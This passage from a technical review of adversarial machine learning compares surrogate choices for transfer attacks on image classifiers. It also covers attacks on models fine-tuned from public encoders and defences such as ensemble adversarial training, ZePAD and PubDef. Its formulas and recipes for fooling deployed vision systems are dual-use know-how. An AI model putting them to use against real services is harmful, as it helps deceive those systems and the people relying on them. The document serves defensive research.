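Two of the nine attacks, SSAH and BIA, were exceptions to the rule on ImageNet, doing slightly better against defended targets with standard surrogates. But neither lowered the targets' accuracy by more than about 1.5 points with any surrogate, so the differences between surrogates were small.

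### How much does secrecy help the defender?

If the best surrogate depends on whether the target is defended, a defender might gain by hiding whether it is. Fenaux and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker picks a standard or a defended surrogate and the defender deploys a standard or a defended model. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate under attack. These are the payoffs for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, in percent.

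| | Standard target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender announces whether the target is standard or defended, the attacker can pick the better surrogate for it. The error rate is then 58.16 percent for a standard target and 36.41 percent for a defended one, so the defender deploys the defended model.

If the attacker and defender choose their models in secret, neither has a single best choice. Against a defended target, the attacker wants a defended surrogate. But if the attacker uses one, the defender would do slightly better with a standard target, and the attacker would then want to switch back to a standard surrogate. Both sides should therefore choose at random, with probabilities set so that the opponent can't gain by favoring either option.

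Let $q$ be the probability that the defender deploys a standard model. The attacker gains nothing by preferring either surrogate when both give the same expected error:

$$58.16\,q+30.01\,(1-q)=34.84\,q+36.41\,(1-q)$$

This gives $q=6.40/29.72\approx 0.215$. Similarly, let $p$ be the probability that the attacker uses a standard surrogate. The defender is indifferent when

$$58.16\,p+34.84\,(1-p)=30.01\,p+36.41\,(1-p)$$

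so $p=1.57/29.72\approx 0.053$. With these probabilities, the expected error rate is

$$0.215\times 34.84+0.785\times 36.41\approx 36.07$$

Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate from 36.41 to 36.07 percent, a difference of 17 of the 5,000 test pictures. The defender must deploy an undefended model about one time in five to get this gain.

On CIFAR-10, secrecy gives no gain against the same attack, because the defended model is the better choice against either surrogate. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, as a real one would, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

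Even these small gains owe something to a feature of the payoffs, which include the errors that the models make without any attack. On ImageNet, that is 24.22 percent for the standard models and 28.34 percent for the defended ones. Subtracting these errors leaves the damage that VNI-FGSM itself causes:

| | Standard target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate | 33.94 | 1.67 |
| Defended surrogate | 10.62 | 8.07 |

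By this measure, the defended target does better against both surrogates, and secrecy adds no benefit. The largest gain on ImageNet, 0.64 points with AutoAttack as the transfer attack, shrinks to 0.04 points. Most of the benefit comes from the standard model's higher accuracy on unattacked images. That is a legitimate reason to deploy it, but it has little to do with confusing an attacker.

The game also leaves out an obvious option for the attacker, which is to attack a standard and a defended surrogate at the same time. Addad and colleagues did something similar with filtered and unfiltered networks, and their images fooled both. If this also works here, hiding the defence would help even less. Differences this small are weak support for keeping a defence secret, although Fenaux and colleagues take their results as a sign that transparency and security conflict more generally.

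### A study in which defended surrogates won everywhere

Both comparisons so far found defended surrogates much worse than standard ones against standard targets. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found the opposite in *Defense That Attacks*. They took 36 ImageNet architectures with published standard weights and produced an adversarially trained version of each. For the main comparison, they used four small architectures as surrogates to attack eight large ones, with standard and adversarially trained versions of both.

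The attacks were untargeted, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and were run on 2,000 images. The attack algorithm, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the input image. The accuracies below are averages in percent. The last column is the drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy without an attack, calculated from the results for individual models.

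| Surrogates | Targets | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3 | 32.9 | 58 |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3 | 26.6 | 66 |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3 | 48.1 | 25 |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3 | 13.2 | 80 |

This study agrees with the other two on adversarially trained targets. Attacks from a standard surrogate made a quarter of the targets' correct answers wrong, while attacks from an adversarially trained surrogate made four fifths wrong. On standard targets, the adversarially trained surrogates still had an advantage, but a smaller one, which contradicts the results of both Djilani and colleagues and Fenaux and colleagues.

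The most likely reason is that these surrogates were only slightly robust. Awad and colleagues trained them with a perturbation limit of 2/255, half the limit RobustBench uses for ImageNet. At 4/255, an ordinary 20-step PGD attack with full knowledge of the four surrogates cut their accuracy to 7 to 14 percent. The least robust target Djilani and colleagues tested kept 25 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

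Earlier research found that a little robustness can help a surrogate. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon used robust features to improve targeted transfer attacks. They also found that adversarial examples from standard networks did not transfer to adversarially trained ones. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2024) studied surrogates trained on slightly altered images and related their success to how smooth the surrogate's loss is and how similar its gradients are to the target's.

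These two properties can conflict. Training with small perturbations smooths the loss, which helps attacks transfer, and if the training is mild enough, the gradients may still resemble those of standard models. Stronger training smooths the loss further but makes the gradients less like those of standard models, and attacks stop transferring to standard targets. On this account, the defended WideResNet that Djilani and colleagues used was too robust for attacks made on it to fool a standard ResNet-50, while the surrogates that Awad and colleagues used were not too robust for their attacks to transfer.

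Another possible explanation is the difference in perturbation limits. Awad and colleagues allowed changes four times as large as the other ImageNet studies did, and eight times as large as those they used in training. Large changes may damage features that all the models rely on, whereas a change of 4/255 may work only if it matches the target's particular weaknesses. Djilani and colleagues tried 16/255 only with standard surrogates. An experiment that varied the surrogate's training limit and the attack's limit separately could show how much each contributes.

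Awad and colleagues instead explain their results by arguing that adversarially trained models share object-level features, so an attack on one damages the others. When they examined which parts of a picture influence each network, they found that an adversarially trained DenseNet relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feathers and patches of background. This could explain the strong transfer between adversarially trained models, but not why strongly defended surrogates did so badly on standard targets in the other studies.

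A surrogate's architecture could also matter more than its robustness. When the target was a standard model from the surrogate's own family, the standard surrogate produced stronger attacks than the adversarially trained one in three of the four families. Attacks from a standard EfficientNet-B0 cut the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 to 14 percent, compared with 23 percent for attacks from the adversarially trained version. The standard versions of DenseNet and the vision transformer also did better within their families. In the MobileNet family, the adversarially trained surrogate did better, cutting the accuracy of MobileNetV3-Large to 11 percent, compared with 21 percent for the standard one. An attacker who knows the target's architecture and knows that it is undefended therefore has some reason to try a standard model from the same family.

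Awad and colleagues warn that publishing robust models helps attackers target other people's models. The three studies support this warning for defended targets, since all three found defended surrogates more effective against them on average. In the first two studies, however, a defended target facing its most effective surrogate still did much better than a standard target facing a standard surrogate, so it doesn't follow that defending a model makes it less safe.

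### Is a more robust surrogate better?

An attacker who expects a defended target can choose among dozens of defended surrogates, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour the one at the top of RobustBench. In the averages from Fenaux and colleagues, the surrogate of median robustness did best on defended CIFAR-10 targets and the most robust one did best on ImageNet, each by less than a point. The least robust surrogate came last on both datasets, although it was the best of the three for four of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10.

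Fenaux and colleagues then divided the remaining defended CIFAR-10 models into ten groups by robustness, picked one model at random from each group, and used each of these to attack all the others. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that among defended surrogates, robustness hardly matters.

Ten models are too few to show whether more robust models make better surrogates. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. The surrogates also differed in architecture, size and type of defence, any of which could hide a moderate effect. The results do show that the most robust model is not always the best surrogate.

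The other two studies can't settle the question, because each used surrogates with roughly one level of robustness. LGV covers only the extreme case, in which the attacker's extra training removed all the robustness and therefore nearly all the benefit. An attacker with enough computing power could avoid the choice by using several defended surrogates at once, as BASES did to get its highest success rates on Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

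### Pre-trained surrogates and surrogates trained from scratch

All the surrogates discussed so far were trained on a full-sized dataset. An attacker might instead train a small network on whatever images are available, or adapt a public model to them. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* compared these options on the image services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. It isn't known which of these services, if any, used defended models, so the results are evidence about pre-training rather than defended targets.

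For object recognition, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* used ten ImageNet classes with about 500 images each. It trained some ResNet surrogates on these images alone. For the others, it started with models pre-trained on all of ImageNet and retrained only the last layer for the ten classes. The study attacked 200 images with nine algorithms, some of which fix a perturbation limit while others search for the smallest perturbation that works.

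Measuring success was difficult because the services return several labels and don't use ImageNet's classes. The study matched the labels by hand and ignored those with low confidence scores. An attack counted as an untargeted success if no remaining label fitted the true class. It counted as a targeted success if a remaining label fitted the surrogate's wrong prediction, even if another fitted the true class.

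Averaged over all combinations of surrogate and algorithm, untargeted success ranged from 6 percent on Alibaba's service to 23 percent on Google's, and targeted success from 3 percent on Baidu's to 10 percent on Google's. In a regression that controlled for the service and the other choices, pre-training lowered untargeted success by 1.8 percentage points. It raised targeted success by 2.0 points, which is large relative to the average targeted rate of between 6 and 7 percent.

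A possible explanation is that the pre-trained surrogates had learned more detailed features. A network trained on about 4,000 images learns only roughly what distinguishes a baseball from a weapon, so its gradients may produce a perturbation that prevents correct recognition without suggesting a specific wrong class. A network trained on over a million images learns more of the features that a commercial service also uses, and an attack on it can add the features of a specific wrong class. This gives the attacker more control over the predicted label, but may leave enough of the original object for the service to recognise it too.

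The gender classification results fit this account. Pre-training raised the rate at which services misclassified women as men by 1.9 points, and the rate for men as women by 1.3 points. With only two classes, any wrong label is the one the attacker was aiming for, so better control over the label should also raise the overall error rate.

But the surrogates for the two tasks were also trained differently. For gender, every layer of the pre-trained networks was trained further, on a larger set of about 8,000 pictures, whereas for objects nearly all the layers stayed frozen. Freezing the layers may have made attacks less effective at causing errors, whatever features those layers contained. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of pre-training from that of extra data, since the pre-trained surrogates had seen far more than the few thousand pictures used to train the others. The SHIELD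 comparison showed a similar pattern even though pre-training added no data there, so extra data may not be the whole explanation.

In the same study, adversarially trained surrogates raised untargeted success by 1.0 point and targeted success by 0.7 points on objects, but lowered the two gender error rates by 2.1 and 1.6 points. These effects are small and inconsistent, so an attacker who doesn't know whether a commercial service is defended can't use them to decide which kind of surrogate to choose.

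## What changes when the target was fine-tuned from a public model?

The surrogates compared so far were mostly trained for the target's own task. Many deployed classifiers are more closely related to the public model they were fine-tuned from. Few organisations have enough pictures to train a large network from scratch, so they download a published one, replace its last layer with a new classifier for their own classes, and train the result on private data. The part they keep, the encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the new classifier turns the features into a label.

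An attacker who downloads the public encoder that the target was built from can mount a gray-box attack, even though no part of the deployed system has leaked. The attacker still lacks the new classifier, its list of classes and the private data. If the defender left the encoder's weights unchanged during training (froze it), the attacker has the exact weights of most of the target, but if the defender retrained the encoder, the attacker knows only its starting weights.

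### Attacking features instead of labels

An ordinary attack raises or lowers a loss for some class, which is impossible when the attacker doesn't know the classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, work on the features instead. They take a picture $x$ and a second picture $x_c$ that the target should confuse it with, and solve

$$\min_{x'}\;\|T_K(x')-T_K(x_c)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x)<P$$

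Here $T_K$ is the output of layer $K$ of the public model, $d$ measures how much the picture has changed, and $P$ is the limit on that change. If the target's first $K$ layers are frozen copies of the public model's and both pictures produce the same output at layer $K$, the later layers receive the same input for both. The target must then give both pictures the same label, whatever its later layers have learned.

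The attacker can rarely match the features exactly, but a near match may be enough. Suppose the new classifier is a single linear layer with weights $w_k$ for class $k$, and the logit of class $c$ leads every other class by at least $m$ on the picture $x_c$. If the attack leaves a distance $r$ between the two sets of features, it still succeeds as long as

$$\|w_c-w_j\|\,r<m\quad\text{for every other class } j$$

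If the lead is 6 and the weight differences have length 2, any distance $r$ below 3 is enough. If the features began 12 apart, the attacker has to close just over three quarters of the gap. The attacker can't check this condition because it depends on private weights, but can reduce $r$ without knowing them.

For an untargeted attack, the simplest method is to push the features of the encoder $g$ away from where they started:

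$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2$$

This is less reliable because the features can change a lot in directions that the new classifier ignores. Wang and colleagues instead use five target images from different classes and keep the altered image that comes closest to one of them.

They also tried a Carlini-Wagner attack on the public model's own labels, and fewer than 0.3 percent of the resulting examples fooled the fine-tuned models. They attribute this to the different classification layers. The choice of attack probably contributed too, since Carlini-Wagner examples also had almost no effect on SHIELD.

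### How much of the weakness survives retraining?

Wang and colleagues built four classifiers from public models, retraining each by the amount that gave the best accuracy. They made 1,000 attempts of each kind of attack on images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. They limited the changes to each image using DSSIM, a measure of visible difference that runs from 0 (identical) to 1, so their results are not comparable with those at 4/255. Accuracy and success rates are in percent.

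| Task | Public model | Frozen layers | Accuracy without an attack | DSSIM limit | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 98.6 | 0.003 | 92.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 88.3 | 0.005 | 95.9 | 100 |
| 43 traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 96.2 | 0.01 | 43.7 | 95.4 |
| 102 flowers | ResNet50 | none | 95.6 | 0.003 | 1.1 | 37.3 |

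(The paper gives the traffic-sign limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another.)

Success falls as retraining increases, but the task, the limit and sometimes the architecture also change from row to row. The traffic-sign model gives cleaner evidence. The attack on it worked best at layer 10, the last frozen layer. It did worse at shallower layers, whose outputs are harder to match with a small change, and at deeper layers, which retraining had altered.

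Fine-tuning every layer doesn't guarantee protection. When Wang and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial for telling ants from bees, the targeted attack succeeded 88.0 percent of the time with a frozen encoder and 87.4 percent with a fully fine-tuned one. They suggest that 25 passes through the data at a low learning rate had hardly changed the weights. The attack was also easy because, with only two classes, any error produces the attacker's chosen label.

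How far the weights move may also explain why the conclusions of two 2019 papers by Rezaei and Liu seem to conflict. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* found that its attack weakened but still worked when the defender retrained more layers, and concluded that this was not an effective defence. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, a survey, names a considerable change to the encoder as the most effective defence. Both can be right if retraining often changes the encoder only slightly.

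Defenders with little data may not be able to change the public model more without losing accuracy. Retraining every layer of the face model reduced its accuracy from 98.6 to 75.9 percent. With 50 training pictures per person instead of 90, unfreezing just two more layers reduced accuracy to 19.1 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for the frozen version. But for flowers, full retraining gave 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 43.6 percent for the frozen encoder.

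*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) compared the layer 8 features of a pre-trained vision transformer and its fine-tuned version on the same images. The two models' features were more alike for adversarial examples than for unaltered images, so fine-tuning had changed the response to ordinary images more than the response to the attack. This is plausible because ordinary fine-tuning includes no adversarial examples and therefore doesn't directly train the model to respond differently to them.

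The paper also suggests that older models trained with labels are most vulnerable in their middle and deep layers, while newer self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled pictures, are most vulnerable in their shallow layers. If so, a defender who retrains only the deepest layers would leave the newer models' most vulnerable layers unchanged.

*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) proposes another explanation for inheritance, that each logit of the fine-tuned model is roughly a weighted sum of the public model's logits. This can be exact for a frozen ResNet18 with a linear classifier. Its 512 features can normally be recovered from the 1,000 ImageNet logits, so any linear function of the features is also a linear function of those logits, apart from a constant. If fine-tuning changes the encoder, the relationship is only a hypothesis.

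### Identifying the public model

A defender might hope to keep the choice of encoder secret. Wang and colleagues found a way to identify it when the encoder is frozen and the target returns scores. The logits of such a model are

$$S(x)=W\,T_{N-1}(x)+B$$

where $T_{N-1}(x)$ are the features, $W$ is the new layer's weights and $B$ its constant terms. For each candidate encoder, the attacker makes pictures whose features are close to zero. If the guess is right, only $B$ remains, and in the models they tested its entries were nearly equal.

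They measured inequality among the outputs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all outputs are equal. Across seven fine-tuned models, with ten images per candidate encoder, the coefficient was below 0.06 for the correct encoder and above 0.44 for the others. The method could even distinguish two releases of Google's InceptionV3. They then attacked a flower classifier built by following Google's own tutorial and succeeded 96.5 percent of the time at a DSSIM limit of 0.001. An attacker therefore needs some queries to identify the encoder, but none to compute the attack.

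### Attacks without a picture of the target's classes

To impersonate a particular person, the attacker above needs a photograph of them. Rezaei and Liu removed this requirement by exploiting the softmax. For each feature $i$, they make a picture that gives that feature a value of about 1,000 and all others zero or less, by minimising

$$\big(F_i(x)-1000\big)^2+0.01\sum_{l\ne i}\max\big(F_l(x),0\big)^2$$

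where $F(x)$ are the encoder's features. If the new classifier gives feature $i$ a weight of 0.02 for one person and 0.01 for another, their logits are about 20 and 10, and the softmax assigns the first person a probability of 99.995 percent. The attacker doesn't know who that will be.

The attack was tested on face recognition models built on a frozen VGG-Face. With five people enrolled, 87.8 percent of the crafted pictures produced a match with over 99 percent confidence, compared with 12.6 percent of random strangers' faces. With 20 people enrolled, the rate for crafted pictures was 79.2 percent. Matching every enrolled person took an average of 48 attempts with five people and 413 with 20.

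These pictures have no perturbation limit and can start from a blank image, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They are also easy to detect, because the attack needs unusually large feature values. The largest feature value in any normal face was 47, and when Rezaei and Liu kept the crafted value to 200 or less, at most 0.27 percent of the pictures worked. A defender who checks the features would stop this version of the attack, but probably not one that imitates the features of a real face.

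Later attacks returned to small changes. *Headless Horseman* (2020) attacked classifiers through their feature extractors without using any information about their labels. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed PAP, which raises the activations of an encoder's early layers. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, then introduced AdvEncoder, which makes one universal perturbation for all pictures and all classifiers built on an encoder. It trains a generator to lower

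$$L=L_{\text{adv}}-5\,\|H(x')-H(x)\|_2+\|x'-x\|_2$$

The term $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the altered picture's features have little similarity to the original's, relative to their similarity to other pictures' features. $H$ extracts fine texture, so the next term rewards changes in texture. The last term keeps the alteration small.

The main comparison used six ImageNet encoders with new classifiers for STL10, a dataset of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The attacker had only CIFAR-10 pictures, and the perturbation limit was 10/255. AdvEncoder's untargeted success rate averaged 56 percent, against 42 percent for the best version of PAP and 49 percent for the strongest older universal attack. The older attacks also used a classifier trained on the encoder's original data, which AdvEncoder did not need.

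STL10 is a favourable test because it shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. But AdvEncoder also succeeded 64 to 82 percent of the time on traffic signs, depending on which of 14 ImageNet encoders the target used, so the attack doesn't require similar classes.

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) found that PAP was the strongest attack when the attacker had full knowledge of the encoder's pre-training, and AdvEncoder was the strongest when that knowledge was partial.

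Zhou and colleagues report that AdvEncoder still worked well after one encoder was fully fine-tuned on ten-class versions of four datasets. The 2018 flower result looks very different, but the two experiments used different encoders and measures of success, and neither paper reports how far fine-tuning moved the weights. Adversarially training the encoder before its release helped the defense only slightly, and a larger perturbation limit made the attack succeed again.

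### Moving the encoder away from its public version

Wang and colleagues tried two defences for a single model. One deletes random pixels and takes a vote over three attempts. On faces, deleting about 40 percent of the pixels cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 30.3 percent but left that of untargeted attacks at 92.5 percent. An attacker could also compensate for the deletions by averaging over them.

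The other defence retrains the whole model and requires its features to differ from the public model's by a minimum total distance:

$$\sum_{x}\big\|\,|W_s|\circ\big(T_K(x)-S_K(x)\big)\big\|_2>D$$

$S_K$ is the retrained model's output at layer $K$, and $|W_s|$ gives more weight to features that matter more to the next layer. These are the results, in percent.

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Targeted success before and after | Untargeted success before and after |
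|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.6 → 95.7 | 92.6 → 30.9 | 100 → 91.5 |
| Irises | 88.3 → 91.0 | 100 → 12.6 | 100 → 94.8 |

The defence takes away much of the attacker's control over which answer the model gives, but it prevents few errors. Similarly, attackers without SHIELD's weights caused many errors but never the ones they wanted. A large distance between the retrained and public models also doesn't guarantee that they behave differently. If retraining doubled every feature and halved the next layer's weights, the distance would be large, yet pictures with matching features in the public model would still match in the new one. The measured fall in targeted success shows that retraining did more than this. Wang and colleagues see no clear countermeasure because the attacker lacks the private data, but they don't test surrogates retrained in the same way on similar pictures.

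*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) fine-tunes a public model to work with a secret key. In the paper's own tests, fully fine-tuned models resisted attacks adapted to the defence, but models fine-tuned with LoRA did not. LoRA keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to them, so the result fits the pattern that smaller changes leave more of the weakness in place.

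### Combining several encoders

A recent defence, ZePAD, replaces the single encoder with three. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, take two public encoders that different self-supervised methods produced and fine-tune both on adversarial examples. They train the third themselves on unaltered local pictures. Each encoder gets its own classifier, and the ensemble averages their probabilities with weights proportional to

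$$c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

where $m_i$ is the highest probability that member $i$ gives to any class. If the three highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09. The idea is that the local encoder will be more confident on ordinary pictures and the other two on adversarial ones.

The main tests used AdvEncoder at 10/255, with ResNet18 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew one of the two public encoders, or both in a second test. The figures are average accuracy in percent over 11 encoders, or over ten pairs in the last column.

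| Task | Undefended, no attack | ZePAD, no attack | Undefended, attacked | ZePAD, one encoder known | ZePAD, both public encoders known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 22.4 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| STL10 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 52.0 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Animals | 88.5 | 98.1 | 54.2 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Traffic signs | 79.2 | 94.5 | 17.2 | 74.9 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet20, a small part of ImageNet | 63.1 | 73.4 | 33.2 | 62.5 | 52.4 |
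| House numbers | 66.4 | 94.6 | 13.1 | 87.0 | 89.1 |

ZePAD resisted these attacks far better than the undefended models. Its large accuracy gains without an attack are less surprising, because it trains encoders on the new task, while the undefended model apparently uses a frozen one. On CIFAR-10, which the public encoders had already been trained on, accuracy without an attack rose by only 0.2 points.

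The test in the last column is gray-box, although Lei and colleagues call it white-box. The attacker has only the two public encoders, while the adversarially fine-tuned weights, the local encoder and the classifiers remain private. Knowing the second encoder seems to have helped the attacker little, since ZePAD's accuracy was higher against the better-informed attacker on four of the six tasks. The two columns average over different encoders, which may explain some of this, but the result also suggests that the attack made poor use of the extra information.

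The paper reports no attack adapted to the whole defence. An attacker could fine-tune the public encoders by the published recipe, train a third on similar pictures and attack all three together. The paper also reports no PGD attack with full knowledge of the finished ensemble. Each attack it reports adds one universal perturbation to every picture, although an attacker with the encoders could compute a separate change for each picture, as Wang and colleagues did. The robust accuracy of 62 to 88 percent with one encoder known therefore measures resistance to a fairly weak attack.

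ZePAD also outperformed Gen-AF, the adversarial fine-tuning method from *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*. With an ImageNet encoder trained with SimCLR and STL10 as the task, ZePAD kept 73.3 percent accuracy under the AdvEncoder attack and Gen-AF kept 62.3 percent. Lei and colleagues say that Gen-AF gains robustness by giving up ordinary accuracy, which falls from 82.0 to 68.7 percent. But their detailed results list the undefended model at only 66.1 percent in this setting, which would mean Gen-AF improves both ordinary accuracy and robustness. In the same comparison, plain adversarial training scored just 22.2 percent without an attack, so the training probably went wrong and the result is weak evidence about the method.

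### What if every member comes from one encoder?

Giving one frozen encoder several classifiers and letting them vote offers no protection against an exact feature match. If $g(x')=g(x_c)$, then

$$f_i\big(g(x')\big)=f_i\big(g(x_c)\big)\quad\text{for every classifier } f_i$$

so each member labels the altered picture as it labels $x_c$, however different the classifiers are. With an imperfect match, the members may disagree, but they all receive the same damaged features.

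Fine-tuning each ensemble member separately could help the defense, because each copy of the encoder would change in its own way. The benefit depends on whether the same images fool all the copies. Suppose an attack gets its chosen label from each of three members 10 percent of the time. It would win a majority vote 2.8 percent of the time if its successes were independent, and 10 percent of the time if they always coincided. Fine-tuning tends to preserve the original encoder's response to adversarial examples, so the true figure may be closer to 10 percent.

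None of the experiments by Wang, Rezaei, Zhou, Lei and their colleagues measured this. Wang and colleagues proposed an ensemble built from separate public models but didn't test it, and they note that an attacker might defeat it by adding up the feature distances for all the models. The closest measurement is of SHIELD, an ensemble whose members came from one public network but kept its original 1,000 classes.

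ZePAD's results show only that combining different encoders can help. When the attack was computed on one public encoder, that encoder alone kept 35.5 percent accuracy on animal pictures. Combining it with two others, without any adversarial fine-tuning, kept 59.4 percent. Measuring how much of this gain comes from using different encoders would require comparing them with three separately fine-tuned copies of the same encoder, and giving the attacker every public encoder involved.

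## Can a defender train against attacks made on public models?

A defender can download the same public models as the attacker, compute attacks on them in advance, and train a private network to classify the altered images correctly. Researchers first did this on ImageNet in 2017, to fix a flaw in the adversarial training methods of the time.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Training on multi-step attacks then required too much computation for ImageNet, so researchers used single-step attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network trained this way can lower its training loss by masking its gradients instead of learning to resist the altered pictures. An Inception v3 network trained on single-step attacks misclassified 26.6 percent of pictures when the attacker used the network's own gradient, and 36.3 percent when the same attack was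 computed on Inception v4. The error rate rose to 64.8 percent when the attacker took a small random step before computing the network's own gradient.

Ensemble adversarial training computes some of the training attacks on other networks. For each batch of pictures, it uses either the current network or one of two or three fixed, pre-trained networks to compute a single-step attack, then replaces half the batch with the results. The network being trained can't weaken the attacks from the fixed networks by distorting its own gradients. "Ensemble" refers to the group of models that supply the attacks, and the training produces a single network.

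The table shows error rates on ImageNet, in percent, with a perturbation limit of 16/256. The last column gives the error rate under the worst of 20 untargeted transfer attacks, computed on three networks not used in training.

| Network | No attack | Single-step attack, white-box | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| The same, single-step adversarial training | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
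| The same, with two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| The same, with three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, standard | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| The same, single-step adversarial training | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| The same, with two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The best network had an error rate of 27.0 percent under the worst transfer attack, about seven points higher than without an attack. Adding a third fixed network hardly helped against transfer attacks and made the white-box result much worse, because training then included fewer attacks on the network being trained. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the attacks from the network being trained, and that variety among the attacks adds little.

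The method did not protect against white-box attacks of more than one step. A two-step attack gave the network with plain single-step training an error rate of 58.3 percent, and networks trained with the new method did about as badly. Their training used only single-step attacks on the network being trained, whereas multi-step adversarial training and white-box attackers search over several steps for the most damaging change to an image.

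Tramèr and colleagues also prove a bound on the errors that a future transfer attack can cause, provided the attack is not much stronger on average than those used in training. This condition seemed to hold in their tests. Multi-step attacks transferred poorly, FGSM was the strongest attack, and combining the three outside networks did not produce a stronger attack than using each one alone.

### From winning defence to standard target

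The condition soon stopped holding. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest between attacks and defences that Google Brain organised in 2017. The Inception-ResNet v2 network from the last row of the table won the first round among 70 entries, with 95.3 percent average accuracy on deliberately easy pictures. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights, and most of the leading entries in the final round built on that network.

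The final winner, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), put a denoising network in front of each of four pre-trained classifiers and averaged their logits. Two of the classifiers had undergone ensemble adversarial training. The denoisers were trained on 14 kinds of attack, most computed on groups of models. This defence averaged 95.3 percent accuracy but fell to 11.8 percent under some attacks. Another team randomly altered each image before passing it to the published network and kept at least 53.6 percent accuracy against every attack submitted.

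Attackers could use the published weights too. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks with momentum attacks. Their untargeted entry used eight surrogate models, three of them trained with ensemble adversarial training. For targeted attacks with small perturbations, they gave the published Inception-ResNet v2 two thirds of the total weight in the ensemble.

This makes some later success rates hard to interpret. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) uses the same eight surrogates and reports an average success rate of 73.0 percent against six models, compared with 66.4 percent for the winning attack. But three of the six target models are also surrogates, so the average mixes white-box and transfer attacks.

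Researchers still test new attacks on these networks, which were three of the eight defences behind the 82 percent result described earlier. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked two of them in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, with standard ImageNet models as surrogates. Their method draws four models at random from a pool of 20 at each step, so it uses the whole pool over time but takes no more computation than an attack on four. The untargeted success rates below are in percent, at 16/255 with momentum, on pictures that all the models originally classified correctly.

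| Surrogates | Inception v3, three fixed networks | Inception-ResNet v2, two fixed networks |
|---|---|---|
| The same four at every step | 78.3 | 69.1 |
| Four drawn from 20 at each step | 93.6 | 89.6 |
| All 20 at every step | 97.2 | 95.2 |

A defence that lost about seven points to the strongest transfer attack of early 2017 now fails almost every time at nearly the same perturbation limit. These results are a poor guide to newer defended models. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, attacks made on standard surrogates fooled those models far less often at 16/255.

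### What PubDef assumes about the attacker

PubDef returns to the same idea with many more public models to draw on. Sitawarin and colleagues designed it for an attacker with these abilities:

- The attacker has the weights of every public model for the task and can run any known attack on them.
- The attacker can't train or fine-tune a model, perhaps because suitable data are unavailable or the effort would cost more than the attack is worth.
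- The attacker can submit adversarial examples to the target but can't use a long series of queries to improve them.

The defender is expected to handle other attacks separately, by keeping the weights secret to rule out white-box attacks and using monitoring or added randomness to hinder query attacks. In *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that an attacker limited to public models is weaker than the usual transfer attacker, who may train a surrogate. They chose this attacker because attacks from downloaded models take the fewest resources, and they expect such attacks to be the most common.

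### From a game to a single network

With $s$ public models and $a$ attack algorithms, the attacker has $s\cdot a$ possible attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues first consider a defender who trains a separate network against each attack and picks a network at random for each image. Suppose there are two attacks, and each network is 95 percent accurate against the attack it was trained on and 50 percent accurate against the other. The defender does best by using each network half the time, which gives 72.5 percent accuracy against either attack.

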